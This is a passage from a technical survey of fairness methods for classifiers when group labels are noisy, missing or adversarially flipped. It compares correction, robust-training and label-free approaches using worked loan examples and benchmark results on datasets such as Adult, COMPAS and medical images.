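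However, the simple correction had the smaller true gap on the X-rays. Bharti and colleagues point out that a developer without true labels couldn't have known this and would see only the limits. This is a reasonable defence of the method as a source of guarantees, but it doesn't show that the method makes decisions fairer. The worst case occurs only if the mislabelled patients are exactly the ones who widen the gap. If the few errors are closer to random, equal rates for predicted groups mean nearly equal rates for the true groups, and moving away from equal rates widens the true gap.

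A hospital that must show a regulator an upper limit on the gap should therefore use the optimal correction. A hospital that mainly wants the smallest likely gap, and has checked that its label errors look random, may do better with the simple correction. Both corrections need a predicted group for every new patient, and the guarantee holds only if the sex predictor is as accurate on new patients as it was in testing.

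### Training with predicted labels

Elzayn and colleagues also use their measurement method to constrain training. The resulting model doesn't need even a predicted group label at decision time. The algorithm minimises mistakes while limiting the regression estimate of the gap, which is calculated from everyone's predicted probabilities. Two further constraints, calculated from the labelled sample, keep both covariances positive or both negative, so the regression estimate remains an upper limit on the size of the true gap as the model changes. The algorithm solves the problem once for each sign and keeps the more accurate model.

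They tested this on voter data from Florida, again with true labels for 1% of the records. An unconstrained model had gaps of 21 to 29 points, depending on the measure. They ran 12 experiments with various limits on the gaps in approval rates, true positive rates and false positive rates, and averaged each over ten trials. Their method met the limit on new data in all 12. Training on the labelled sample alone never did, and neither did Mozannar and colleagues' method for missing labels, which applies the fairness constraint only to people with true labels. An earlier method for noisy group labels met the limit once.

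Accuracy results were more mixed. The new method was often about as accurate as the others and sometimes more accurate, even though it reduced the gap much more. These results suggest that a large set of predicted labels can add a lot to a small set of true ones. But each experiment limited only one rate, and equalised odds requires limiting two. Also, the theoretical guarantee applies to a random choice among all the models found during training, whereas the experiments used the single best one.

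### Language models as group predictors

Language models can predict a person's group from text, including a record written out as text, without a table of surnames. In the method of Xian, Wan and Zhao described earlier, the same model also predicts the outcome.

Conditional independence is doubtful in this arrangement because both predictions come from the same information. If a high income makes a model more likely to label an applicant as a man, it will mislabel high-earning women more often than other women. High-earning women are also the women it is most likely to predict will repay. Women's approval rate then looks lower than it is, as it did for the bank that recorded approved women as men. The footballer study avoided this problem by predicting nationality and wage from different information.

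A language model that gives only its best guess of a person's group creates the same bias as thresholding. Asking for probabilities avoids this bias only if the probabilities are accurate among people with the same outcome. A bank can check this by comparing them with true labels for a sample of repayers and a sample of defaulters. The guarantee of Bharti and colleagues holds for any group predictor, including a language model, but a bank would have to measure U_m and U_w again whenever it changed the model or the prompt.

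## Label errors of unknown form

Sometimes a bank knows roughly how many of its group labels are wrong but not which ones. The errors could be harmless, or they could fall on exactly the applicants whose wrong labels make an unfair classifier look fair. Robust methods protect against every pattern of error that fits what the bank knows, but the resulting classifier is usually less accurate.

### How far recorded groups can mislead

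In *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) use total variation distance to measure how much label errors could distort a group's rates. The distance between a true group and the recorded one is the largest difference between them in the probability of any one event. Approval is an event, so the approval rates of people who are women and people recorded as women can differ by at most this distance.

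The invented bank listed 40 of its 200 creditworthy women as men. The 160 recorded women are 80% of the true group, so the distance for women is 20%. The recorded women's approval rate must be within 20 points of the true 60%, and it was 75% when the bank had refused all 40 missing women. The 440 recorded men include 40 women, so the distance for men is at most 9%. The measured gap can therefore be wrong by up to 20 + 9 = 29 points.

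Theorem 1 applies the same reasoning to training. If a classifier meets a fairness limit on the recorded groups, each true group exceeds the limit by at most its distance, γ. For true positive rates, γ must be measured among applicants who would repay. If a bank knows γ only for all applicants in a group, the errors could all be among those who would repay, so the possible excess is γ divided by their share of the group. If γ is 10% and half the group would repay, the excess could be up to 20 percentage points.

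Measuring the distance exactly requires true labels. Wang and colleagues prove that the group's flip rate can be used instead if the recorded group is the same size as the true one, meaning that as many people are wrongly included in the group as are wrongly left out. Without that condition, the flip rate can be far below the distance. None of the invented bank's men have wrong labels, yet the distance for men can be 9%. If a group makes up 5% of repayers and 10% of the labels are wrong in each group, the distance for the smaller group can be as high as 68%.

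### Two robust training methods

The first method, distributionally robust optimisation, considers every population within distance γ of each recorded group and requires the fairness limit to hold for all of them. In a training sample, such a population is a set of weights on the cases. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Adjust the model slightly to reduce the training loss plus a penalty for each broken limit.
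2. Raise the penalty for any group whose limit the model breaks.
3. Shift each group's weights towards the cases that make the violation worse, moving at most a share γ of the total weight.

It keeps the version of the model with the lowest loss among those that met the limits.

The second method, soft group assignments, turns the audit of Kallus and colleagues into a training constraint. The bank needs a small dataset with true and recorded groups, which might show that 10% of recorded women are men. The dataset doesn't show whether those men would repay or whether the model approves them. A soft assignment fills this in by giving each combination of prediction, outcome and recorded group a probability of belonging to each true group. Among recorded women, the probability of being a man must average 10%, and the classifier must meet the limit under every assignment consistent with the known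 rates. Unlike the first method, this one can use the direction of the errors, for example if women are often recorded as men but men are never recorded as women.

The set of possible assignments depends on the model's predictions, so it changes during training. Wang and colleagues give an ideal algorithm that finds the best model for the current penalties in every round and returns a random mixture of these models. They prove that this mixture comes as close as desired to the best classifier that meets the limits, but each round requires solving a problem that may be too hard. Their practical version, which has no guarantee, uses a linear program to find the worst assignment for the current model, then makes one small adjustment to the model and the penalties.

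Both methods can set requirements that no useful classifier can meet. Suppose a bank approves 80% of all repayers and lets each group's rate fall at most 5 points below that, to 75%. If 10% of the repayers recorded in each group might not belong there, each recorded group needs a rate of 85% to guarantee that the true group's rate is at least 75%. But the recorded groups' rates average 80%, so they can't all reach 85%. The bank can meet this requirement only by approving almost every repayer or almost none. Soft assignments give the same figures when the groups are equal in size and 10% of each recorded group belongs to the other. A robust limit is therefore practical only if the gap it permits is about as large as the uncertainty about the labels.

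### Results on income and credit

The first case study used the Adult census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, with three racial groups. Each group's true positive rate could be at most 5 points below the overall rate. An ordinary model had an error rate of 14.5% and exceeded this limit by 2.3 points. Constrained training with correct labels met the limit with an error rate of 14.6%.

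Wang and colleagues then changed between 10% and 50% of the labels at random. Training that ignored the label errors stayed about as accurate, but its violations for the true groups grew with the noise. Both robust methods kept the average violation at or very near zero, with these error rates:

| Labels changed | Distributionally robust | Soft assignments |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.2% | 14.8% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 15.7% |
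| 30% | 21.6% | 15.8% |

Predicting a low income for everybody would be wrong about 24% of the time. With 30% of labels changed, the distributionally robust model removed a 2.3-point excess but lost three quarters of the ordinary model's accuracy advantage over that prediction. Soft assignments lost much less accuracy.

These results seem inconsistent with the guarantees. With a permitted shortfall of 5 points and at least 10% of labels wrong, a model that met the robust limits would have to recognise almost all high earners or almost none. Recognising at most 5% of them would give an error rate of about 23%, higher than any in the table. Training probably didn't enforce the full worst case, since the algorithms search for it only approximately and the researchers allowed some extra slack. Random relabelling also makes small racial groups look larger, which breaks the condition for using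 the flip rate as the distance. The experiments are better evidence that the methods are useful in practice than that their worst-case guarantees hold.

The second case study is closer to equalised odds. The task was to predict default among 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, with three levels of education as the groups. Each group's true positive rate could be at most 3 points below the overall true positive rate, and its false positive rate at most 3 points above the overall false positive rate. The ordinary model exceeded these limits by 2.6 points. With correct group labels, constrained training removed the excess and left the error rate at 18.0%. With noisy labels, both robust methods met the limits on average but made more mistakes than training that ignored the noise, and the distributionally robust method was generally the less accurate of the two.

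### Using known flip rates for every pair of groups

A bank that knows more about its label errors doesn't have to plan for the worst case. The method in *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* assumes that labels are wrong at random, and that the bank knows the probability H_ij that a member of group i is labeled as a member of group j. It also requires each label to be right more than half of the time.

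Suppose 1,000 repayers include 200 from a minority and 400 from each of two larger groups, and the bank approves 50% of the minority repayers and 80% of the others. Group labels are right for 70% of the minority and 90% of the others, with errors split evenly between the remaining groups. The recorded approval rates are then about 57% for the minority and 78% for each larger group, a gap of 21 points instead of 30. As with randomised response, inverting the matrix H recovers the number of repayers and the number of approved repayers in each true group, and dividing the second by the first gives the true rates. These "denoised" rates replace the recorded ones in the training constraint, which requires the lowest group's rate to be at least τ times the highest.

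With high probability, the resulting classifier has a training loss no higher than that of the best fair classifier, and its true ratio is at least τ − 3δ, where δ is a tolerance that the bank chooses. The data required grows in proportion to the VC dimension and, apart from a logarithm, to

(M / (λδ))²

M measures the noise. For two groups, it is 1 divided by the factor by which random flips shrink a gap. λ is a lower limit on the share of all people who are in a given group and count towards the numerator of its rate under the best fair classifier. For true positive rates, these people are the group's approved repayers, and for false positive rates, they are its approved defaulters. A good classifier approves few defaulters, so its λ for false positive rates can be very small.

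The published constants are far too large for planning. With a VC dimension of 10, flip rates of 30% and 10%, λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem would require about 650 billion records. If the bank misestimates H, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error in the matrix, at least for approval rates with two groups.

The paper's experiments compared the denoised constraints with several other methods. This table shows accuracy and the ratio of the lowest false positive rate to the highest, with sex as the attribute in Adult and race in COMPAS:

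| Method | Adult accuracy | Adult ratio | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 80% | 0.45 | 67% | 0.57 |
| Constraint on recorded groups | 76% | 0.78 | 56% | 0.86 |
| Soft assignments | 70% | 0.76 | 56% | 0.85 |
| Hardt correction | 77% | 0.89 | – | – |
| Denoised constraint, τ = 0.9 | 77% | 0.91 | 53% | 0.93 |

The denoised constraint had the highest ratios, but the classifiers that reached them were hardly more accurate than giving everyone the same prediction, which would be right about 76% of the time on Adult and 53% on COMPAS. A looser setting, τ = 0.7, was a more useful compromise on COMPAS, with an accuracy of 64% and a ratio of 0.72. The researchers measured fairness with noisy labels in the test data, so the true groups may have been further apart than these ratios suggest.

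### When someone chooses which labels to change

Knowing the flip rates does not help if the label errors are deliberate. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021), in *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, consider an adversary who sees the whole training sample, knows the learning algorithm, and can change a share η of the group labels, choosing which ones to change. This covers coordinated misreporting and accidental errors that happen to fall where they do the most harm.

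An adversary who changes a few labels can make a method designed for random flips much less accurate. Celis and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial cases on which an ordinary classifier was almost perfectly accurate and already met the limit on approval rates. When the adversary changed 5% of the labels, the denoised method's accuracy fell from 100% to 80% because the method corrected for a pattern of errors that wasn't there. The accuracy of their own method stayed above 99%.

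That method needs only η and λ, and it has two constraints. The first requires the ratio between the recorded groups' rates to reach a threshold slightly below τ:

τ · ( (1 − η/λ) / (1 + η/λ) )²

The full version adds a small allowance for sampling error to η. The threshold is relaxed because the adversary can make the best fair classifier look unfair, and a strict threshold would then exclude it. The first tolerance in the two-step procedure of Woodworth and colleagues is loose for a similar reason.

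The second constraint requires the share of people counted in the numerator of each recorded group's rate to be at least λ − η. This excludes classifiers whose true rates an adversary could easily hide. For example, if a model approves only ten women among thousands of applicants, changing ten labels can greatly distort women's recorded approval rate.

When η is below λ/2 and there is enough data, the error rate is at most about 2η above that of the best fair classifier, and the true ratio is at least about

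τ − 8ητ / (λ − 2η)

The invented bank gives an idea of suitable values for λ. Approved women who would repay are 12% of its applicants, and approved women who would default are 3%. If the best fair classifier has similar shares and τ is 0.9, the guarantees are:

| Labels changed | Extra error, at most | True positive ratio, at least | False positive ratio, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 points | 0.84 | 0.64 |
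| 0.5% | 1 point | 0.57 | no guarantee |
| 1% | 2 points | 0.18 | no guarantee |

For equalised odds, the false positive rate is the weak point. Better analysis could improve the constants but not the general pattern. For approval rates, Celis and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a ratio much closer to τ than order η/λ unless its error rate is allowed to be almost 25 percentage points above the best. They also prove that if λ can be arbitrarily close to zero, no method can guarantee useful levels of both accuracy and fairness, however few labels the adversary changes. Both results assume a reasonably rich hypothesis class.

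### Why a rare group makes a few errors decisive

A small construction shows where these limits come from. A bank has 10,000 past applicants who would all repay, and only 100 of them are women. It must choose between two rules, one that approves everyone except freelancers and one that approves everyone except seasonal workers. There are two possibilities for the true groups:

| | Possibility A | Possibility B | Records after the attack, in both cases |
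|---|---|---|---|
| 50 freelancers | all women | all men | 25 women, 25 men |
| 50 seasonal workers | all men | all women | 25 women, 25 men |
| 9,900 others | 50 women, 9,850 men | 50 women, 9,850 men | 50 women, 9,850 men |

In either case, the adversary needs to change only 50 labels, or 0.5% of the total, to produce the records in the last column. The bank then can't tell the two possibilities apart. If it refuses freelancers and possibility A is true, it refuses half of the women and no men, a gap of 50 points. If it refuses seasonal workers and possibility B is true, the gap is the same. In each case, the other rule would have had a gap of only half a point. More data with the same proportions of errors wouldn't help. Checking accuracy wouldn't help either, because each rule refuses 50 people who would repay.

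If half of the 10,000 applicants were women, the wrong rule would refuse 50 of 5,000 women, a gap of one percentage point. The adversary's power depends on the number of wrong labels relative to the size of the smaller group, not the size of the whole dataset.

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, used constructions of this kind to prove lower bounds against a different adversary. Chance selects a share α of the records, and the adversary can rewrite their features and outcomes as well as their group labels. Let P be the share of applicants who belong to the group with fewer repayers and would repay. For some hypothesis classes and populations, whatever the learning method, there is at least an even chance that its gap in true positive rates exceeds that of a better available rule by

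α / (2(1 − α)P)

up to a maximum that is normally 100 points. With 1% of records corrupted, this is 2.5 points if P is 20%, 10 points if P is 5% and 51 points if P is 1%. The same attack raises the error rate by about one point.

A variant of the attack leaves accuracy at its best possible level and harms only fairness. Konstantinov and Lampert consider this the more worrying case, because a bank would soon notice an inaccurate model but could use an accurate but unfair one for years, especially if it doesn't collect group labels from new applicants. They also show that methods that minimise a weighted sum of error and the gap between groups match the lower bounds up to constant factors. The bounds cover approval rates and true positive rates, but they also matter for equalised odds, because a large gap in true positive rates violates it whatever the false positive rates are.

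### What randomised decisions can repair

Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, give a more optimistic analysis of the same adversary. If a bank requires equal rates in its records, it may have to reject the best fair rule because the adversary has made it look slightly unfair, and every other rule that meets the requirement may be much worse. They therefore let the bank ignore its chosen rule for a small share of each group and decide those cases by a weighted coin toss.

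For equal approval rates, the cost is small. If a group makes up a share r of applicants, the adversary can change its recorded approval rate by at most

α / ((1 − α)r + α)

which is less than about α/r. The bank needs to randomise roughly that share of the group's decisions, so it affects only about r × α/r, or α, of all applicants. The loss of accuracy is of order α, the same as for learning from corrupted data with no fairness constraint. For equal true positive rates the loss is of order √α, and no method can do better.

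Under equalised odds, the loss can be large even when α is small. Suppose 100 of a bank's 10,000 loan applicants are women, and an adversary can rewrite about 100 records. For each woman, the adversary adds a copy of her file with the opposite outcome. Women's files now contain no information about repayment, so any rule's true positive rate among recorded women equals its false positive rate. Equalised odds then forces the two rates to be equal for men as well, so the classifier is no better than chance for 99% of applicants. If the bank needed only equal true positive rates, it could keep an accurate rule for men and randomly adjust women's approvals to match the men's true positive rate.

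Blum and colleagues measure the accuracy of classifiers that look fair on the corrupted data. They don't limit the gap between the true groups, so their results don't change the lower bounds on unfairness. In the example with freelancers and seasonal workers, choosing between the two rules at random for each applicant would reduce the worst possible gap from 50 points to about 25, which is still very large.

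### The price when errors are mild

Robust training lowers accuracy whether or not an adversary exists. In the Adult case study, the distributionally robust method raised the error rate by more than five points when 20% of labels were wrong, even though the errors were random. Celis and colleagues give an example in which that method's accuracy can be arbitrarily close to 50%.

Their own method also loses accuracy on real data. They changed 3.5% of the sex labels in COMPAS, with two attacks that targeted people who had received a negative prediction from the best fair classifier. The robust method raised the ratio of the groups' positive prediction rates from 0.80 to 0.92 under the first attack and 0.91 under the second, but accuracy fell from 67% to 60% and 61% respectively. The Hardt correction had a ratio of 0.87 and an accuracy of 65% under the first attack, and 0.83 and 58% under the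 second. An organisation that doesn't expect a deliberate attack might reasonably prefer the simpler Hardt correction.

When label errors were random, Celis and colleagues found that their method made similar trade-offs to methods designed for such errors. They acknowledge that the specialised methods can do better when the bank knows the error probabilities, as it does with randomised response. Checking a sample of labels is therefore often more useful than choosing a more cautious algorithm, particularly if the bank checks enough people from its smallest group-outcome cells. A sample can show whether approved and refused applicants have wrong labels equally often, and can justify a smaller γ or η.

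An audit can use the worst case without reducing the model's accuracy, because it doesn't change the model. The invented bank that had refused all 40 of its misrecorded women would measure a gap of −2 points, apparently in women's favour. If it knew only the two distances, it could report that the true gap was between −31 and 27 points, a range that includes the actual gap of 20.

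## Training with no group labels, and how the methods compare

A bank with no group labels can't measure any group's error rates, so it can't train for equalised odds directly. Training minimises a penalty for error, called the loss, and the bank can still see which applicants have a high loss. Methods for this situation try to reduce the loss of the worst-off group without knowing who belongs to it. Researchers often call this goal Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who wanted institutions to benefit the worst-off as much as possible.

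### Minimising the worst loss over reweightings

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) is about services such as speech recognition, which can work well on average but badly for people with a minority accent. Those people may stop using the service, and retraining on the remaining users then makes it even worse for people with that accent.

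The method assumes only that every group makes up at least a share α of the population. Any such group corresponds to a reweighting of the data: for a group with a 20% share, each member gets a weight of 5 and everyone else gets zero. Training covers all reweightings within a certain distance of the original data, measured as the average squared difference between a person's weight and 1. For this group the distance is 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 1 = 4. The worst average loss among all reweightings within that distance is at least as high as the average loss of any group with a share of 20% or more.

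An equivalent formula avoids searching over the weights. For any threshold η, a group's average loss is at most

η + √( E[ max(0, loss − η)² ] / α )

To see why, consider how far each person's loss exceeds η, counting losses below η as zero. A group's average loss exceeds η by at most the average of these excesses, which is at most the square root of their average square. The average square within the group is at most the population's average divided by α, because the group has at least that share. Training chooses the model and the threshold that make the bound smallest. (The published constant is larger than necessary. For α = 0.2 it multiplies the root mean square excess by 5.7, but 2.2 is enough.)

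People with a loss below η have no influence on the model, and everyone else's influence is proportional to how far their loss exceeds η. If η is 0.5, a person with a loss of 2.5 has four times the influence of a person with a loss of 1.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on autocomplete systems trained on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Online workers retyped tweets in one of the two dialects and said whether they would keep using the system. Workers were grouped only by the dialect of the tweets they were given, not by the dialect they spoke. The researchers then simulated how the number of users would change over time. The method raised median satisfaction among users assigned African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%. Satisfaction in the other group fell slightly.

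The bound can be very loose for yes/no decisions. The invented bank makes 230 mistakes per thousand applicants, and women are 40% of applicants. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, the method guarantees only that women's error rate is at most about 75%, although their actual rate is 27.5%. For a group that makes up 20% of applicants, the bound is 100%, because 230 mistakes are enough to fill the whole group. The worst-off "group" can therefore be a collection of misclassified people with nothing else in common. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) also describe this risk in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*. Partly because of it, Hashimoto and colleagues call their own approach unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions.

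### Letting an adversary choose the weights

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, limit which groups of people can get extra weight. Their method trains two models in turn. A learner predicts the outcome, and an adversary tries to raise the learner's weighted loss by giving each of the n people a score f between 0 and 1. The weight of person i is

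1 + n · f(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σ f(xⱼ, yⱼ)

The adversary takes features and outcomes as input, but not the learner's mistakes on individual people. It can raise the weight of people in a particular neighbourhood who repaid their loans, for example, but it can't single out scattered mistakes that follow no pattern. A simple linear adversary worked best on the small datasets in the paper.

This table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for the group with the lowest value. Higher is better. It includes two versions of the Hashimoto method, one tuned as its designers recommend and the other for the best overall AUC.

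| Dataset | Ordinary training | Hashimoto method | Hashimoto method, tuned for overall AUC | Adversarial reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| Law school | 0.790 | 0.638 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.572 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

Adversarial reweighting helped slightly on two datasets and hurt slightly on COMPAS. Lahoti and colleagues suggest that it works when features and outcomes reveal group membership. A linear model could predict race with 90% accuracy on Adult and 94% on the law school data, but only 61% on COMPAS. This evidence is weaker than it looks because about 85% of the people in Adult are white, so always guessing "white" would be almost as accurate.

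Wrongly recorded outcomes are a problem for both methods, because the people affected look like people the model serves badly. In a test on Adult, the Hashimoto method was run on the assumption that every group made up at least 20% of the data. Its performance for women fell sharply once more than 20% of the recorded outcomes were wrong. Adversarial reweighting also got worse, but less abruptly.

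### Equal losses can hide unequal error rates

A low loss for the worst-off group doesn't imply equalised odds. Suppose a bank has 100 repayers and 100 defaulters of each sex and can choose between two classifiers:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Men approved: repayers, defaulters | 90, 30 | 75, 25 |
| Women approved: repayers, defaulters | 70, 10 | 75, 25 |
| Error rate: men, women | 20%, 20% | 25%, 25% |
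| Error-rate gap | 20 points | 0 |

A method that minimises the worst group's error rate chooses A, which makes equally many mistakes for men and women. But those mistakes favour men, because A approves more of the men than of the women in both outcome groups. Only B satisfies equalised odds. Someone who cares most about total harm to the worst-off group could reasonably prefer A, so the two goals reflect a real disagreement about fairness.

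The same thing happens in medicine. Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, note that radiology models often have similar AUCs for Black and white patients but, with a single cut-off, miss more disease in Black patients and give more false alarms for white patients.

A smaller gap between groups' error rates doesn't necessarily help the worst-off group. Lahoti and colleagues compared their method with one that penalises such gaps. On the Adult dataset, the penalty method brought the false positive rates of men and women within five percentage points of each other, but its lowest group AUC was 0.835, compared with 0.867 for ordinary training.

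Methods that target the worst-off group may still reduce differences in error rates as a side effect. Luo, Li and colleagues tested this with the two methods above and one of their own in *Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients* (2024). Their method links people whose data would change the model in similar ways during training, and shares weight among them so that a single unusual case can't get too much. The equalised-odds figure adds up differences between many pairs of groups, so it is not the error-rate gap. All figures are percentages.

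| Dataset and method | Lowest group AUC | Equalised-odds difference | Overall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, ordinary training | 41.1 | 42.1 | 64.3 |
| COMPAS, Hashimoto method | 44.2 | 31.7 | 56.1 |
| COMPAS, adversarial reweighting | 44.3 | 31.9 | 56.2 |
| COMPAS, linked cases | 44.9 | 29.1 | 57.2 |
| Insurance claims, ordinary training | 48.3 | 47.7 | 73.3 |
| Insurance claims, Hashimoto method | 49.1 | 39.5 | 68.6 |
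| Insurance claims, adversarial reweighting | 48.9 | 39.1 | 68.8 |
| Insurance claims, linked cases | 50.3 | 33.6 | 69.6 |

In Luo and colleagues' study, the differences between groups shrank by up to a third, but on COMPAS the models became little better than guessing. Guessing would score 50% for every group and so show no difference between them. The worst-off group gained only three or four points of AUC, while overall AUC fell by seven or eight. Lahoti and colleagues found that adversarial reweighting barely reduced overall AUC on COMPAS. Part of this contrast may be due to how the two studies chose their final models. Luo and colleagues stopped training when the worst group's results stopped improving, which requires group labels, while Lahoti and colleagues tuned for overall AUC.

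Kurian and colleagues tested a simpler method called JTT ("just train twice"), which trains a model, gives more weight to the cases it got wrong, and trains again. They measured unfairness by dividing the lowest group's true positive rate by the highest group's, doing the same for false positive rates, and subtracting the average of the two ratios from 1. On 3,300 eye scans, JTT reduced unfairness from 0.354 to 0.273, but AUC fell by 0.061. A method that used group labels to target equalised odds reduced unfairness to 0.226, and AUC fell by only 0.006.

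### Tuning with stand-in groups

Many methods described as needing no group labels still use them to choose settings such as how long to train. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses worst-group accuracy to select the final version of every method it compares. *ProME* (2026) trains its main model without group labels but uses a labelled validation set to tune and select it.

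Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access*, propose a substitute called Antigone, which uses a model's own mistakes:

1. Train several ordinary models with different settings. For each one, divide the validation set into people it classifies correctly, who stand in for the advantaged group, and people it misclassifies, who stand in for the disadvantaged group.
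2. Calculate the average features of each stand-in group, and keep the model for which the two averages are furthest apart.
3. Use that model's stand-in groups to tune a method such as JTT.

On CelebA photographs, for example, men made up 4% of the blond people whose hair colour the model classified correctly and 65% of those it misclassified. The stand-in groups were therefore strongly associated with sex.

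The argument for step 2 uses the same model of label errors as Lamy and colleagues. If a share α of the advantaged stand-in group and a share β of the disadvantaged one really belong to the other group, and these people are typical of their true groups, then

distance between stand-in averages = (1 − α − β) × distance between true averages

The true distance is fixed, so the largest measured distance indicates the most accurate stand-in groups. The paper squares the factor, which doesn't change which model ranks first. The same factor relates the measured gap in true positive rates to the true gap, so a model with a smaller measured gap should also have a smaller true gap.

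But the stand-in groups depend on a model's decisions, so their members are not typical. The invented bank's model approves 440 of the 600 people who would repay and refuses 80 men and 80 women. Its gap in true positive rates is 100 points when measured with its own stand-in groups. If a new model also approves the 80 refused men but none of the 80 women, the measured gap falls to 50 points, while the true gap doubles from 20 to 40. Veldanda and colleagues acknowledge that the errors can depend on the individual case, and they don't claim that the theoretical guarantee applies to Antigone.

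Antigone still worked well in experiments. Tuning adversarial reweighting with it raised worst-group accuracy on Adult by up to 11.6 percentage points, and JTT tuned with it came close to JTT tuned with true group labels. The experiments also measured the gap in true positive rates but not in false positive rates, so they cover only half of equalised odds. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) describes another method that needs no group labels for training or validation, and it had higher worst-group accuracy than JTT.

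### Fourteen methods on four datasets

Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023), in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, compared methods that rely on correct group labels, methods that tolerate wrong ones and methods that use none. Two of the four tasks were to predict public health insurance coverage and employment from Californian census records. The other two were to predict law school admission and hospital readmission of diabetes patients. Sex was the protected attribute.

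They flipped each person's recorded sex with a probability between 10% and 90%, trained every method on 80% of the data, and tested it on the rest. They repeated this ten times at each noise level and measured fairness with the true labels.

| Type of method | Consistently good | Mixed or poor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (2 methods) | – | Logistic regression and random forests were accurate, but their fairness changed with the noise on three datasets |
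| Relies on correct labels (7) | Reweighting each combination of group and outcome; the training game of Agarwal and colleagues | Reject-option classification was unfair on every dataset; learned fair representations had unstable accuracy |
| Tolerates wrong labels (3) | The method of Mozannar and colleagues | Both robust methods of Wang, Guo and colleagues had poor accuracy |
| Uses no labels (2) | Adversarial reweighting | The Hashimoto method had poor accuracy on two datasets |

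The other three methods, which all rely on correct group labels, had mixed results. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that methods that use no group labels and methods that tolerate noisy ones can match those that rely on correct labels, and that a more complex noise-tolerant method may not always be necessary.

This conclusion is less encouraging for a bank without labels, because adversarial reweighting was unstable on the insurance task and did not equalise error rates on the employment task. It was stable and fair on the other two datasets, but even ordinary models sometimes had roughly equal error rates on those.

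The training game also stayed fair when half of the labels were wrong. At that level the labels contain no information about sex, so they can't explain the fairness. One likely reason is that the game's classifier, unlike the ordinary models, doesn't use sex as an input when it makes decisions. Noise above 50% is a less severe test than it seems, because flipping 90% of the labels is the same as flipping 10% and swapping the group names.

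The fairness measure can also be small when the gaps are large, because it averages the signed differences in true and false positive rates, and opposite differences cancel. For example, a bank might approve 90% of men who would repay and 10% of men who would default. If the figures for women are 70% and 30%, the differences are −20 and +20 points and the measure is zero, although the error rate is 30% for women and 10% for men.

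The study did not test the Hardt correction. Reject-option classification also changes a finished model's outputs, but its poor results are not evidence against the Hardt correction. Ghosh and colleagues warn against generalising from four datasets and one binary attribute. They add that an organisation needs group labels to test whether a label-free method works in its own setting and keeps working as the population changes.

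### Newer benchmarks

Vargas and Delgadillo (2026) show in *Analysis of Performance and Fairness of Classification Algorithms* that wrong labels in the test data can make a model look fair. They flipped up to 40% of group labels, outcomes or both in four datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German credit records and records of online students. They trained random forests, support vector machines and logistic regression without any fairness method. Their fairness measure averages the absolute differences between groups in true and false positive rates, so opposite differences can't cancel out.

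Errors in the outcome labels reduced accuracy on every dataset except COMPAS, where the pattern was less clear. Errors in the group labels hardly affected accuracy but slightly reduced the measured unfairness on every dataset except the German one. Vargas and Delgadillo warn that this improvement may not be real. They added the errors before splitting the data, so the test labels contained errors too. With two groups of equal size, flipping 40% of the group labels at random shrinks a measured gap to a fifth of its true size if the classifier ignores the recorded label. The German dataset is also too small to show much. Its test set has 200 people, about 60 of whom have the rarer outcome, and chance could easily produce a ten-point difference between groups of 30.

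Dentcheva and Tian used a better design in their tests on Adult. They flipped 20% of the group labels in the training data, kept those in the test data correct, and repeated the comparison 100 times.

The measured harm from wrong labels also varies between benchmarks. The FairSplit method of Shkabrii and colleagues lost all its benefit at a flip rate of 30%, but that failure was easy to see because the groups' error rates in that dataset were very far apart to begin with. On a dataset where ordinary training is already nearly fair, a method that has no effect can look robust to wrong labels.

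Rankings of methods also depend on tuning. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (2024) found that many methods offer competitive trade-offs between equalised odds and accuracy once researchers tune each one properly. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) cites work that judged the Adult, COMPAS and German credit datasets unsuitable for comparing such methods, and much of the evidence on unreliable labels comes from them. A test on an organisation's own data is therefore a better guide than a published ranking.

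### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mainly on which labels an organisation has and what it knows about their errors. When group and outcome are recorded in separate datasets, *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) gives a simple way to find every combination of the two that fits the data, and shows that useful estimates are possible even when the datasets partly disagree.

| Information available | Method | Assumption to check | Sign of failure |
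|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels for past and new applicants | Hardt correction of the most accurate score | Every group-outcome cell has enough held-out cases, and the law allows use of the label | Accuracy falls sharply, or the gap returns on new data |
| Correct labels for past applicants only | Constrained training | The smallest cell is large enough for the hypothesis class | The gap is much larger on held-out data than in training |
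| Labels with random errors | Constrained training with a tighter tolerance | Errors are unrelated to decisions within each cell, and the flip rates are accurate | In a checked sample, approval rates differ between people with right and wrong labels |
| Labels randomised for privacy | Two-step procedure adapted to the known flip rates | People follow the scheme and reuse their first answer | Estimated group counts are negative, or estimated rates exceed 100% |
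| Correct labels for people who chose to answer | Training on everyone, with the gap measured on those who answered | Recorded features explain any link between answering and decisions | A follow-up survey of people who didn't answer gives a different gap |
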